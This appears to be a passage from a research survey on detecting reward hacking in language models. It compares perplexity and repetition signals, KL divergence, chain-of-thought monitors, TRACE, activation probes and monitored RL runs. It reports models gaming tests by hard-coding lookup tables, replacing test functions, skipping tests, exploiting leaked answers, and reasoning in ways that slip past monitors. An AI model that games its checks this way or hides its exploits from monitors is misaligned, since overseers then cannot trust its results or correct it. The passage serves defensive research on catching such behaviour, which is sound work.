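where X is the prompt and response, Y records which response people preferred, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards S for predicting the preference. The second penalises it for retaining anything else, and β sets the size of the penalty.

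An early version came with a measure called the Cluster Separation Index, which flagged extreme outliers among these compressed responses. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced it with a statistical test:

1. Compress many responses from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and record their mean and how their numbers vary together.
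2. Compress each new response and compute its Mahalanobis distance from that mean, which counts a deviation as larger if the original responses seldom varied in that direction.
3. Calculate how often an original response would be at least that far away, assuming a normal distribution, and flag the new response if the answer is below 1%.
4. Report the share of flagged responses, called the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP).

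Suppose S has only two numbers, which are independent and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 among the original responses. One new response differs from the mean by 2 on the first number, and another differs by 2 on the second. Both are the same ordinary distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are (2/2)² = 1 and (2/0.5)² = 16. By the second measure, about 61% of original responses would be at least as far from the mean as the first new response, but only 0.03% would be as far as the second, so the test flags only the second. When Miao and colleagues tried ordinary distance instead, hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily.

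The tests covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. When the models were trained with a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first, then rose sharply as hacked responses appeared. Outliers among a standard reward model's own activations did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, so the compression seems necessary for detection. Compression also made the reward model slightly more accurate on unfamiliar data. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% for Llama 2 7B and from 77.3% to 78.5% for Qwen2.5 7B.

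These results provide little evidence about competent exploits. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacks by following guidelines that listed excessive caution, off-target answers, and verbose or repetitive text, none of which describes an exploit such as a lookup table. Someone could notice most of these faults without knowing how the reward worked.

### A loop and a lookup table, measured by hand

These signals behave differently on the two failed attempts at `second_largest`. Suppose the loop repeats "Then sort the list." 200 times, and each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token. The third column is for the correct program, which is the function header followed by `return sorted(set(xs))[-2]`.

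| Signal | Loop | Lookup table | Correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 1,000 | 51 | 18 |
| Most appearances of any 30-token sequence | 195 | 1 | – |
| Distinct two-token sequences | 0.5% | 86% | 88% |
| Perplexity | 1.02 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Minimum KL divergence of a policy that always does this | 3.2 | 6.9 | 0.7 |

The first three rows are counts. The perplexities are based on invented probabilities. Each token in the loop's first sentence gets 0.2, and each later token in the loop gets 0.99. Each token in the two programs gets 0.6, except the one that commits the model to a lookup table, which gets 0.001.

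The repetition counts catch the loop immediately but can't distinguish the lookup table from the correct program. The loop has the lowest perplexity of the three. The lookup table began with a token that had a one-in-a-thousand probability, but averaging over 51 tokens nearly hides it.

The last row uses the fact that a policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at least log(1/q) if the policy always does something that the reference does with frequency q. The table assumes that the reference loops on 4% of attempts, writes a lookup table on 0.1% and solves the task on 50%. Under these assumptions, a policy that always exploits the tests with a lookup table has moved further from the reference than one that always loops, because the reference loops more often than it writes lookup tables. KL divergence can therefore register an exploit that every text-based signal misses.

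But the divergence doesn't show whether the change is an exploit. If a policy began every program with a comment that the reference wrote once in a thousand attempts, its divergence would also be at least 6.9. Rare exploits also barely raise the divergence. If the policy used the lookup table on 1% of attempts, ten times as often as the reference, the minimum would be only 0.014.

Length does not consistently distinguish exploits from honest work. The lookup table is almost three times as long as the correct program, but exploits can also be shorter. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes a set of artificial transcripts, written by Claude Sonnet 5, in which the median length was 805 words for exploits and about 1,080 for honest solutions.

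### Degenerate output can look too normal

Repetitive text also had low perplexity in a real experiment. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a policy that earned a bonus for responses that a reference model rated as probable, provided they also passed a check. The average log probability per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which corresponds to a drop in perplexity from about 4.5 to 2.0. But the bonus led the policy to produce repetitive text. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%, while the average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and the quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

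To catch both loops and gibberish with perplexity, developers therefore need a lower limit as well as an upper one. The lower limit will also cause false alarms, because some correct text, such as an accurately quoted software licence, is very predictable too.

Collapse into fixed responses is visible only when responses are compared, so Hollinsworth and colleagues had GPT-4o rate them in batches. Each batch received one rating from 0 to 1 for broken text, such as repeated tokens or nonsense, and another for templated style, such as repeated openings. The researchers averaged the two ratings, so a policy that wrote clean text from a single template would score only about 0.5.

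"Statistical oddity" thus covers several unrelated properties. Loops are repetitive but probable, gibberish is improbable but doesn't have to repeat, and a template shows up only when many responses are compared. Even among degenerate failures, a tool that catches one kind can miss another.

These tools do catch exploits that take a degenerate form. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* reports that one of its certainty-based rewards led to severe repetition, with a repetition ratio of 0.18 compared with less than 0.05 for the others. A model becomes more certain of the next token when it repeats itself, so the repetition probably earned reward. A repetition count could detect it without any information about the reward.

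An upper limit on perplexity should catch gibberish that a reward model scores highly. But Zhang and colleagues had to scramble the policy's text to get that gibberish, and they conclude from earlier research that reward hacking mostly produces meaningful text.

### How ordinary are exploits?

Some exploits produce ordinary text. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a judge that added a bonus for one superficial feature, such as certain words, a blessing, or praise for the response itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, despite a KL penalty in the training objective. When asked, the original model produced the favoured words, blessings or self-praise in 95 to 100% of trials, so such text is unlikely to stand out as an anomaly.

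Even comparing the proxy reward with the true reward may not reveal an exploit. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) scripted three runs of an agent reconciling six orders with delivery records. In the first, the agent made honest mistakes on three orders. In the second, it marked three unfinished orders as complete. In the third, it removed three orders from the list that the score covered. Every run earned a perfect proxy score, although only half the orders were done correctly. The report from the third run was literally true, so reading it would have done little to reveal the exploit.

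#### Agreement between scorers

Another way to look for odd output is to check whether several scorers disagree about it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) presents a method that lowers the reward wherever several value estimates, or several human raters, disagree. The method relies on the explicit assumption that the amount of disagreement limits the average error in the reward, so that large errors occur only where disagreement is high. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, with simulated raters.

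The assumption fails when every scorer has the same blind spot. If three copies of the `second_largest` test suite grade the lookup table, they all agree that it passes. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) similarly explains that disagreement between reward models misses many exploits because the models learned from the same data and share its biases.

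#### Exploits that look strange

Other exploits are easy to spot, often because the model names them. *hacktrace* (2026) translated a model's internal activations into words as it wrote code. Words like "hardcoded" and "expected" were more prominent in cheating code, and a detector using 19 such words separated cheating from honest solutions to the same problem with an AUROC of 98.8%. However, 93% of the cheating programs had a comment naming the shortcut, so much of that signal came from the model's own description. A model that left out the comments would be harder to catch. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a small detector's AUROC fell to 62% when the researchers removed the agent's written reasoning.

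*U-Space* (2026) tests more directly whether exploits look odd to a model. The researchers compared internal activations on matched pairs of cheating and honest responses, and translated the difference into words. These included "ironic" and "bizarre" for Gemma 4, and "grotesque" for Qwen3.5. A detector built from these words also recognised methods of cheating that weren't used to build it, but the researchers report that it misses cheats that don't look strange. They also supplied the cheating responses themselves, and at least one contained a sentence addressed to the judge, which is much stranger in an answer than a small table of numbers.

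All these detectors learned from examples of cheating. They show that exploits often leave traces, but a repetition count or a perplexity limit would not detect a trace such as the word "hardcoded".

Response length can reveal an exploit without such training, but it may not be clear what the length has revealed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Near the end of about 24,000 training steps, its responses became very long and its reward dropped sharply. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for an answer in the required format, and the reward recovered.

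A plot of response length would show both changes, but it would not show that the long responses were a breakdown and the short ones a working strategy. The paper calls the short answers reward hacking because they skip the reasoning. But if they were as accurate as the earlier answers, the model was still doing the prediction task, and the short answers were reward hacking only if the developers also wanted the reasoning.

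### When an exploit is a large departure

The claim that exploits look ordinary is least convincing when an exploit changes behaviour completely. A car that stops on a highway ramp behaves differently from one that merges, and the difference should show up in a measure of distance between the two policies.

Training penalties provide some indirect evidence that tools responding to general departures from a model's usual behavior also catch exploits. Beigi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on coding tasks where it could hard-code answers or alter the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of gamed solutions from 3.8% to 56.9%. The share was 43.7% with a KL penalty and 36.1% with an InfoRM reward model, so both methods prevented some exploits.

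The KL penalty and InfoRM may have reduced exploits mainly by limiting learning of every kind. The share of held-out test problems solved also fell, from 37.1% to 34.8% with the KL penalty and to 36.0% with InfoRM. A penalty can reduce exploits this way without distinguishing them from other behavior, so its success doesn't establish that the same signal would detect them.

#### The POLYNOMALY benchmark

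The closest direct test is POLYNOMALY, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2022 alongside their experiments on network size. A detector has to find the bad policies among networks of different sizes. For each of five tasks, the researchers provided one trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network whose true reward was acceptable. One of them labelled between 10 and 23 other networks per task as acceptable or problematic, leaving out ambiguous cases.

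Their detectors ran the unknown policy in the simulation and compared the probabilities that it and the trusted policy gave to each possible action, at every step in the epidemic simulation and every tenth step in traffic. One measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the two sets of probabilities and then takes the mean of each set's KL divergence from that average. If the trusted policy is split 90 to 10 between two actions and the unknown policy 10 to 90, the average is 50 to 50 and the divergence is 0.37, out of a possible 0.69. The other measure, the Hellinger distance, is half the sum of (√p − √q)² over the actions and runs from 0 to 1.

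The detector then scored the whole run by either the mean of the distances or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
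| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The figures are AUROCs, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The figures are also imprecise. The bottleneck task has nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 27 pairs, so 88.9% means the detector ranked 24 pairs correctly. A single unusual policy among the three acceptable ones could have changed the result considerably.

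The mean Jensen-Shannon divergence did worst on the epidemic task and the task where cars stop on the ramp, both of which had phase transitions. The range did much better than the mean on both. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists this kind of detector as suited to sudden transitions, but these results give that claim only limited support.

One possible explanation is that an exploit can depend on a few decisive moments. Suppose one policy differs from the trusted policy by a Hellinger distance of 0.2 on each of 200 days, while another matches it exactly on 190 days and differs by 1 on the other ten. The first looks worse by mean distance (0.2 against 0.05), but the second looks worse by range (1 against 0). A policy that imposes restrictions early in an epidemic may resemble the second. But the range was the weaker detector on the other three tasks, so a developer would need to know what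 sort of exploit to expect before choosing between the two measures.

POLYNOMALY also can't show that distance identifies exploits specifically. The labels depend on how low a policy's true reward was relative to the others', so a network that drove badly would also count as problematic. None of the detectors had been tuned on degenerate failures, so the benchmark tests whether a general measure of difference can catch exploits, not whether a loop detector can.

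### When skill looks like an exploit

Pan and colleagues chose smaller networks as the trusted policies because these networks earned a reasonable true reward without exploiting the proxy. For the task with the stranded cars, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units. Such a network is a safe reference partly because it can't do much, which also makes it a poor standard for a more capable policy.

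Suppose a small trusted policy merges 60% of the time and gets stuck on the ramp the other 40%. A larger, honest policy merges 95% of the time. Another large policy exploits the proxy, merging only 40% of the time and stopping on purpose the other 60%. The honest policy is at a Hellinger distance of 0.10 from the trusted policy, and the exploiting policy is at 0.02. A detector that flags distance would therefore score the honest policy as five times as suspicious as the exploiting one.

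The same thing could happen with language models. If a small model fails most of a set of programming problems, a larger model that passes the tests will produce very different output, whether it solved the problems or exploited a flaw in the tests. A short, simple exploit might even be closer to the small model's attempts than a long correct solution would be.

A fairer reference would be an honest model of about the same ability. Developers could train one on a more complete test suite, or use an earlier version that they had inspected carefully. But someone would have to verify that the reference is honest, which is the problem the detector was supposed to solve. Comparing with several references would help show which differences come from ability alone.

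### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tuned a detector on loops or gibberish and then run it unchanged on competent exploits. The closest recent result is about transfer between different exploits. Beigi and colleagues trained classifiers, which they call auditors, to recognise exploits from a reward model's internal activations. They trained separate auditors on sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), excessive length, and gaming of coding tests, then tested each on the other two exploits.

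Auditors transferred well between sycophancy and excessive length, with AUROCs of 75 to 77%. Transfer to or from coding was weaker, at 55 to 62%. The auditor trained on length had an AUROC of 79% on length exploits but 55% on coding, hardly better than guessing. Excessive length is the closest of the three to a degenerate failure, so these results are the best available hint that detectors for broken or bloated text will not find programs that pass tests by cheating. They are only a hint because padding is still orderly text and an auditor is far more elaborate than a repetition count.

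A direct test would need four kinds of output from the same tasks: degenerate failures, exploits, honest failures and correct solutions. The honest failures are needed because a detector could otherwise score well by flagging anything that went wrong, and Kezendirane's scripted runs show that an honest mistake and an exploit can have identical proxy and true rewards. The exploits should come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions to cheat, and researchers should test each one with and without its comments, because models often name their shortcuts there.

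The researchers would set each detector's threshold using only degenerate and correct outputs, so that the detector falsely flagged, say, 1% of the correct ones. They would then apply the same threshold to the exploits and the honest failures, matching the two groups for length. For KL divergence and similar measures, they would repeat the test with a weak reference model and with an honest reference model as capable as the policy.

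The sample would have to be fairly large. Kezendirane had only 14 exploit attempts in one comparison, and the 95% interval around an AUROC of 80% ran from 66% to 93%, so the detector could be mediocre or very good.

A detector for degenerate output would transfer to exploits if it caught most of them but flagged few honest failures. If it flagged exploits and honest failures equally often, it would be detecting failure in general. A distance measure that worked only with the weak reference and also flagged the strongest honest solutions would mostly be measuring skill.

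## Tools built to catch exploits, and how they fare on weaker models

Loop counters and perplexity limits examine only the text a model produced. Tools built to catch exploits examine how that text earned its score, so they depend more on the model. For example, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useless if the model writes none. These tools include the hidden tests and direct questions to the model described earlier, as well as others that use the chain of thought, the model's internal activations, or estimates of how likely an exploit is before one appears.

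Studies of these tools usually report recall, the share of exploits that a tool catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If half of all responses are exploits, a tool that flags everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, so a tool can get a middling F1 without distinguishing exploits from other responses.

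### Reading the chain of thought

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) tested a monitor on one of OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models during its training. The model worked as an agent that had to add features to code until all the unit tests passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, which was given a record of the agent's work and asked whether the agent had tried to edit, skip or otherwise cheat the tests. One version received the whole record, and another received everything except the chain of thought.

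During training, the agent found two exploits that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing tool skip them. Both left a recognisable string in the code, so the researchers could find uses of them with a text search and count how many each monitor had caught.

| Monitor | Chain of thought included | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
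| GPT-4o | No | 60% | 81% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 95% | 77% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 12% | 83% | 0.21 |

The F1 scores follow from the other two columns. True precision was probably higher, because the monitors looked for any kind of exploit, while the text search counted only two kinds.

In both misses that Baker and colleagues show, GPT-4o detected the exploit but excused it. It excused one because the agent had also written some working code, and the other because it judged that the skipped tests covered only optional features. A stricter prompt might fix both. GPT-4o-mini often gave no verdict, so its low recall may come from trouble following instructions in a long prompt.

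A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only if it can understand that reasoning and the reasoning is relevant to the model's action. A monitor that understands only English fails on a model that reasons in French, even when the reasoning is complete. No monitor can recover a decisive step from reasoning that leaves it out. Baker and colleagues found their monitors less effective on simple exploits that a model can use without planning, such as phrases or formatting that a reward model happens to score highly.

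Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, tested how much planning matters for catching exploits. They trained a model on math problems with the right answer in the prompt. Even a 72-billion-parameter monitor was poor at catching the model using an answer that was stated directly. The monitor could catch the model when the answer was written as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, because the model then had to work out the result in its chain of thought.

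### How much reasoning does the reward need?

If a model can earn a reward without most of its reasoning, it may be using a shortcut, however careful the reasoning looks. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a test called TRACE:

1. Cut the chain of thought at several points between its start and its end.
2. At each cut, force the model to answer immediately. For mathematics, draw five answers and average their rewards. For code, draw one program and record the share of tests it passes.
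3. Plot that reward against the share of reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.
4. Flag the response if its area is larger than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

In the invented example below, both responses end with the expected answer, but one model worked it out and the other took it from the prompt.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
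|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.325 |
| Response using a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

Each strip's area is its width, 0.25, times the average of the rewards at its two ends. For the leaked answer, the first strip is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and the other three are 0.25 each. If the model averaged 0.4 before training, TRACE would flag only this response.

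Wang and colleagues planted four loopholes. In mathematics, they either disguised the answer as the problem's ID number or made the checker accept any negative number. In code, they either put a solution in the prompt and told the model not to use it, or made the checker accept any program containing the word `else`. They identified exploits by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one, or repairing the checker, and looking for responses that then failed.

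Exploits of the negative-number loophole were especially hard to see. The model often reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of its answer, so the reasoning contained little for a monitor to flag. TRACE caught these exploits because the answers it forced were already negative when it cut the reasoning off early.

TRACE's F1 was over 65% higher than a 72-billion-parameter monitor's in mathematics and over 30% higher than a 32-billion-parameter monitor's in code. On a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, where the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In code, TRACE reached only about 0.6, while the monitor stayed below 0.1. Response length and KL divergence did not help detect exploits, because both changed in much the same way in exploiting and honest models.

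TRACE can also help developers find a loophole they don't know about. Wang and colleagues divided responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished the problems in each group. The model identified the leaked ID numbers, but it failed to do so when they grouped the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead.

The method works only if the task is harder than its loophole, and `second_largest` doesn't meet this condition. A competent model can write the correct function without reasoning, so the area would be close to 1 for both the correct program and the lookup table. Wang and colleagues saw a related problem with multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, where models came to rely less on their reasoning, probably because they could guess from the possible answers. A model that reasons for too long on easy problems also gets a higher score without exploiting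 anything. If the model already exploited tasks before training, its high starting average makes later exploits harder to detect.

### Reading internal activations

Detectors that read activations can work even if a model writes no reasoning. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built one for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, and recorded activations from the last four layers as both versions wrote. For each layer, a sparse autoencoder converted the activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A simple classifier used these features to estimate the probability that each token came from the reward-hacking version. The detector averages these probabilities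 over the tokens and layers and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

They tested the detector on unfamiliar versions of the same models, trained on different mixes of the two kinds of data. They compared its results with GPT-4o's judgements of whether each answer was an exploit. The table gives F1 scores for answers written without a chain of thought.

| Share of reward-hacking examples in training | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
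|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

These scores are encouraging, but a high F1 is easier to reach when exploits are common. If 80% of the answers were exploits, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.89. The detector also learned to tell two versions of a model apart rather than to tell individual exploits from honest answers, so it may partly be recognising the style of the reward-hacking examples.

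The signal's timing varied by model. When the models wrote a chain of thought, Llama's score was highest near the start and then fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's pattern depended on the training mixture. A rule that checked only the first few dozen tokens might work for Llama but miss exploits in Qwen.

An activation detector works only if the model it monitors shares the relevant representation with the model it was built on. Baker and colleagues point out that two models may represent a concept such as "elephant" with completely different activations, even though the word means much the same in any model's text. Developers can therefore use a text monitor on a new model immediately, but would normally have to rebuild an activation detector. Wilhelm and colleagues showed that a detector can keep working after further fine-tuning of one base model, but they did not test it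 on a model of another size or family.

A detector for one kind of misbehaviour may not detect another, even on the same model. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read activations, on Qwen3-4B. They trained some probes on the exploit itself and others on a related behaviour in unrelated text, such as general deception. They also used Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, to judge the responses. The figures are AUROCs from before they used any monitor in training.

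| Exploit | Probe trained on this exploit | Probe trained on related behaviour | Qwen3 235B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the function that runs the tests | 98% | 84% | 82% |
| Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | 91% | 65% | 69% |
| Inventing facts in a biography | 92% | 68% | 66% |

Probes trained on the exploit itself did best in every row, but developers can train one only after finding the exploit. The other two tools did much worse on medical advice and biographies than on code. A replaced test function is visible in the code, but nobody can tell an invented date from a real one without checking it.

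### Estimating exploits while they are rare

All of these detectors work only once a model has produced an exploit. EleutherAI tried to estimate the chance of an exploit while exploits were still too rare to show up in ordinary testing. It fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS 20B, called the donor, to write exploits without reasoning, then let the donor reason before answering. It used the first few words of the donor's reasoning to start the response of the model under study, and that model wrote the rest.

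These openings make exploits far more common than normal. To correct for this, the method weights each exploit by p/q, where p is the probability that the model under study would write the opening by itself and q is the probability that the donor would. Suppose 20 of 100 samples share an opening, and ten of those 20 lead to an exploit. If q is 0.2 and p is 0.00001, each exploit has a weight of 0.00005. The ten weights add up to 0.0005, and dividing by 100 samples gives an estimate of 0.000005, or one exploit in 200,000 attempts.

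EleutherAI compared these estimates with the exploit rates it measured by sampling the model many times without any added opening.

| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of about 60 to 100,000, so a low estimate doesn't mean that a model won't exploit its tasks. The final estimate is an impossible rate of more than 100%, because a few samples with large weights can dominate the average.

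The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few saved versions and used its slope to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. The AUROC was 90% with data up to about step 6 and 100% with data up to about step 14. But there were only 16 cases, and in eight of them the model had never been trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish between two kinds of training. The models were also trained on supervised examples of exploits rather than with reinforcement learning, in which nobody knows beforehand which exploits will emerge.

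This tool also depends on a close match between models. With openings from a donor based on Qwen 3 8B, the AUROC fell to 63% and 82% at the same two points. GPT-OSS donors often mentioned the exploit within their first four words, but Qwen donors usually did so only halfway through their reasoning or later. Openings written by Claude did no better than guessing.

### Monitors in a training run

The clearest comparison of monitors during reinforcement learning uses the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from the probe experiments. *Steering RL Training* (December 2025), an earlier report by the same three researchers, describes the coding environment. The model solves LeetCode programming problems, and the prompt gives the name of the function that will test its code. If the model defines a function with that name, the model's function replaces the real one.

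Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this flaw in only 0.09% of responses. In every run without a monitor, exploiting became the dominant behavior within about 80 to 100 training steps. In the evaluation after training, 79% of responses were exploits, and another 14% solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function.

The researchers then used monitors either to penalize flagged responses by lowering their reward or to screen them out of the training update. They ran each setup three times.

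- **True labels:** Penalties kept exploiting at about 0%. Screening allowed 0.9%.
- **True labels with random errors, 90% accurate:** Penalties failed in one of the three runs, and exploiting averaged 15%.
- **Probe:** Penalties kept exploiting at 0%, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. Screening failed in one run.
- **Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge:** Accuracy was only about 50%, but the judge caught roughly 85 to 95% of exploits. Penalties still gave some protection, while screening failed in two runs. In both cases the model learned less about programming.

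With so few runs, a difference of one failure could be luck. The later paper by Wong and colleagues used ten runs per setup and twice as many training steps, and its results were less favourable. Most runs ended in exploiting when the penalty came from a probe or from Qwen3 235B. The type of probe probably explains part of the difference, because the earlier probe was trained on examples of this exploit and the later one on general deception. When Wong and colleagues switched to a probe trained on the exploit, it suppressed exploiting.

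The judges' accuracy before training was a poor guide to these outcomes. Four large models judged a fixed set of responses with similar accuracy, between 85 and 92%, but the more capable ones tended to do better during training, where a model can learn to escape its monitor. After training with GLM 5.1 as judge, the model solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was the judge.

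Better monitors also helped with the other exploits, to varying degrees. In the biography task, a standard judge had no effect, while a stronger judge with a lower threshold reduced exploiting by 86 percentage points. The best probe reduced it by only 9 points. Easier problems reduced exploiting even without a monitor. All runs on the standard coding problems ended in exploiting, compared with 60% of runs on problems the model could already solve about half the time.

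The researchers turned off the model's chain of thought to save money, so these experiments did not test TRACE or a monitor that reads reasoning.

### What happens with weaker models

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test across model sizes, using monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters on eight models that had learned to exploit mathematics problems. Larger monitors did better, though the 72-billion-parameter monitor was only slightly better than the 14-billion one. Stronger models were harder to catch, which the researchers attribute to those models' more convincing reasoning.

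The monitors may have caught the weaker models for the wrong reason, which would make this result less encouraging for monitoring them. In one of the mathematics experiments, the monitor relied mostly on logical errors in the reasoning. A weak model also makes logical errors when it isn't cheating, so a monitor that treats errors as evidence of cheating could flag an accidental pass as an exploit.

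The weakest model in the study, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned to skip its chain of thought when trained with the checker that accepted any program containing `else`. Wang and colleagues had to leave it out of the comparison because TRACE and the reasoning monitor both need a chain of thought to analyze.

Tools that read a model's reasoning can also miss more exploits early in training. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At step 15, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no such word, compared with 16.7% of 192 at step 44. Many of the early exploits looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. Baker and colleagues saw the same trend in a smaller experiment, where GPT-4o read only the agent's chain of thought. The share of exploits it caught rose to almost 100% by the middle of training.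 The monitor stayed the same throughout, and the share rose because the agent became more open about its plans.

A monitor can do badly with an inexperienced model that states no plan, do well once the model plans openly, and do worse again with a stronger model whose reasoning looks sound. No single study has followed a monitor through all three stages. Baker and colleagues suggest that larger models may need to write down less of their reasoning, which would make monitoring even harder, but they did not test this.

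There is a little direct evidence about broken output. In 12 of the 670 training runs for the paper by Wong and colleagues, the model stopped solving problems but didn't exploit them either. The paper includes an empty response, one filled with blank lines, and one that turned into gibberish, and the monitor scored all three 0. Those scores are reasonable as measures of exploitation, but a developer who watched only the monitor would think the run was going well. These are selected examples, so they don't show how monitors score broken output in general.

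Nobody seems to have run these tools on a matched set of loops, accidental passes and unstated exploits. The table gives expected results for `second_largest`, based on how each tool works.

| Tool | Loop | Accidental pass, `sorted(xs)[-2]` | Lookup table with no stated plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor | Finds no exploit | Finds no exploit, unless it mistakes an error for cheating | Misses it in the reasoning, but may catch it in the code |
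| TRACE | Gives a score near 0, because early answers also fail | Flags it, because the model can write it at once | Flags it, and the correct program too |
| Activation detector | Unpredictable, since its training had no loops | Probably finds no exploit | May catch it |
| EleutherAI's estimate | Counts no exploit | Counts an exploit if a stricter checker rejects the program | Underestimates it, since the donor's openings usually state a plan |

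The first TRACE entry assumes that the model can't do the task. Phi-4-reasoning often looped after finishing the mathematics. If a model like this had the right answer within the first quarter of its text, a forced answer would earn 0 at the start and 1 at every later cut, giving an area of 0.875, and TRACE would probably wrongly flag the loop as an exploit. Wang and colleagues avoided most cases like this by scoring only responses that had earned the full reward, and a simple repetition count beforehand would remove most of the rest.
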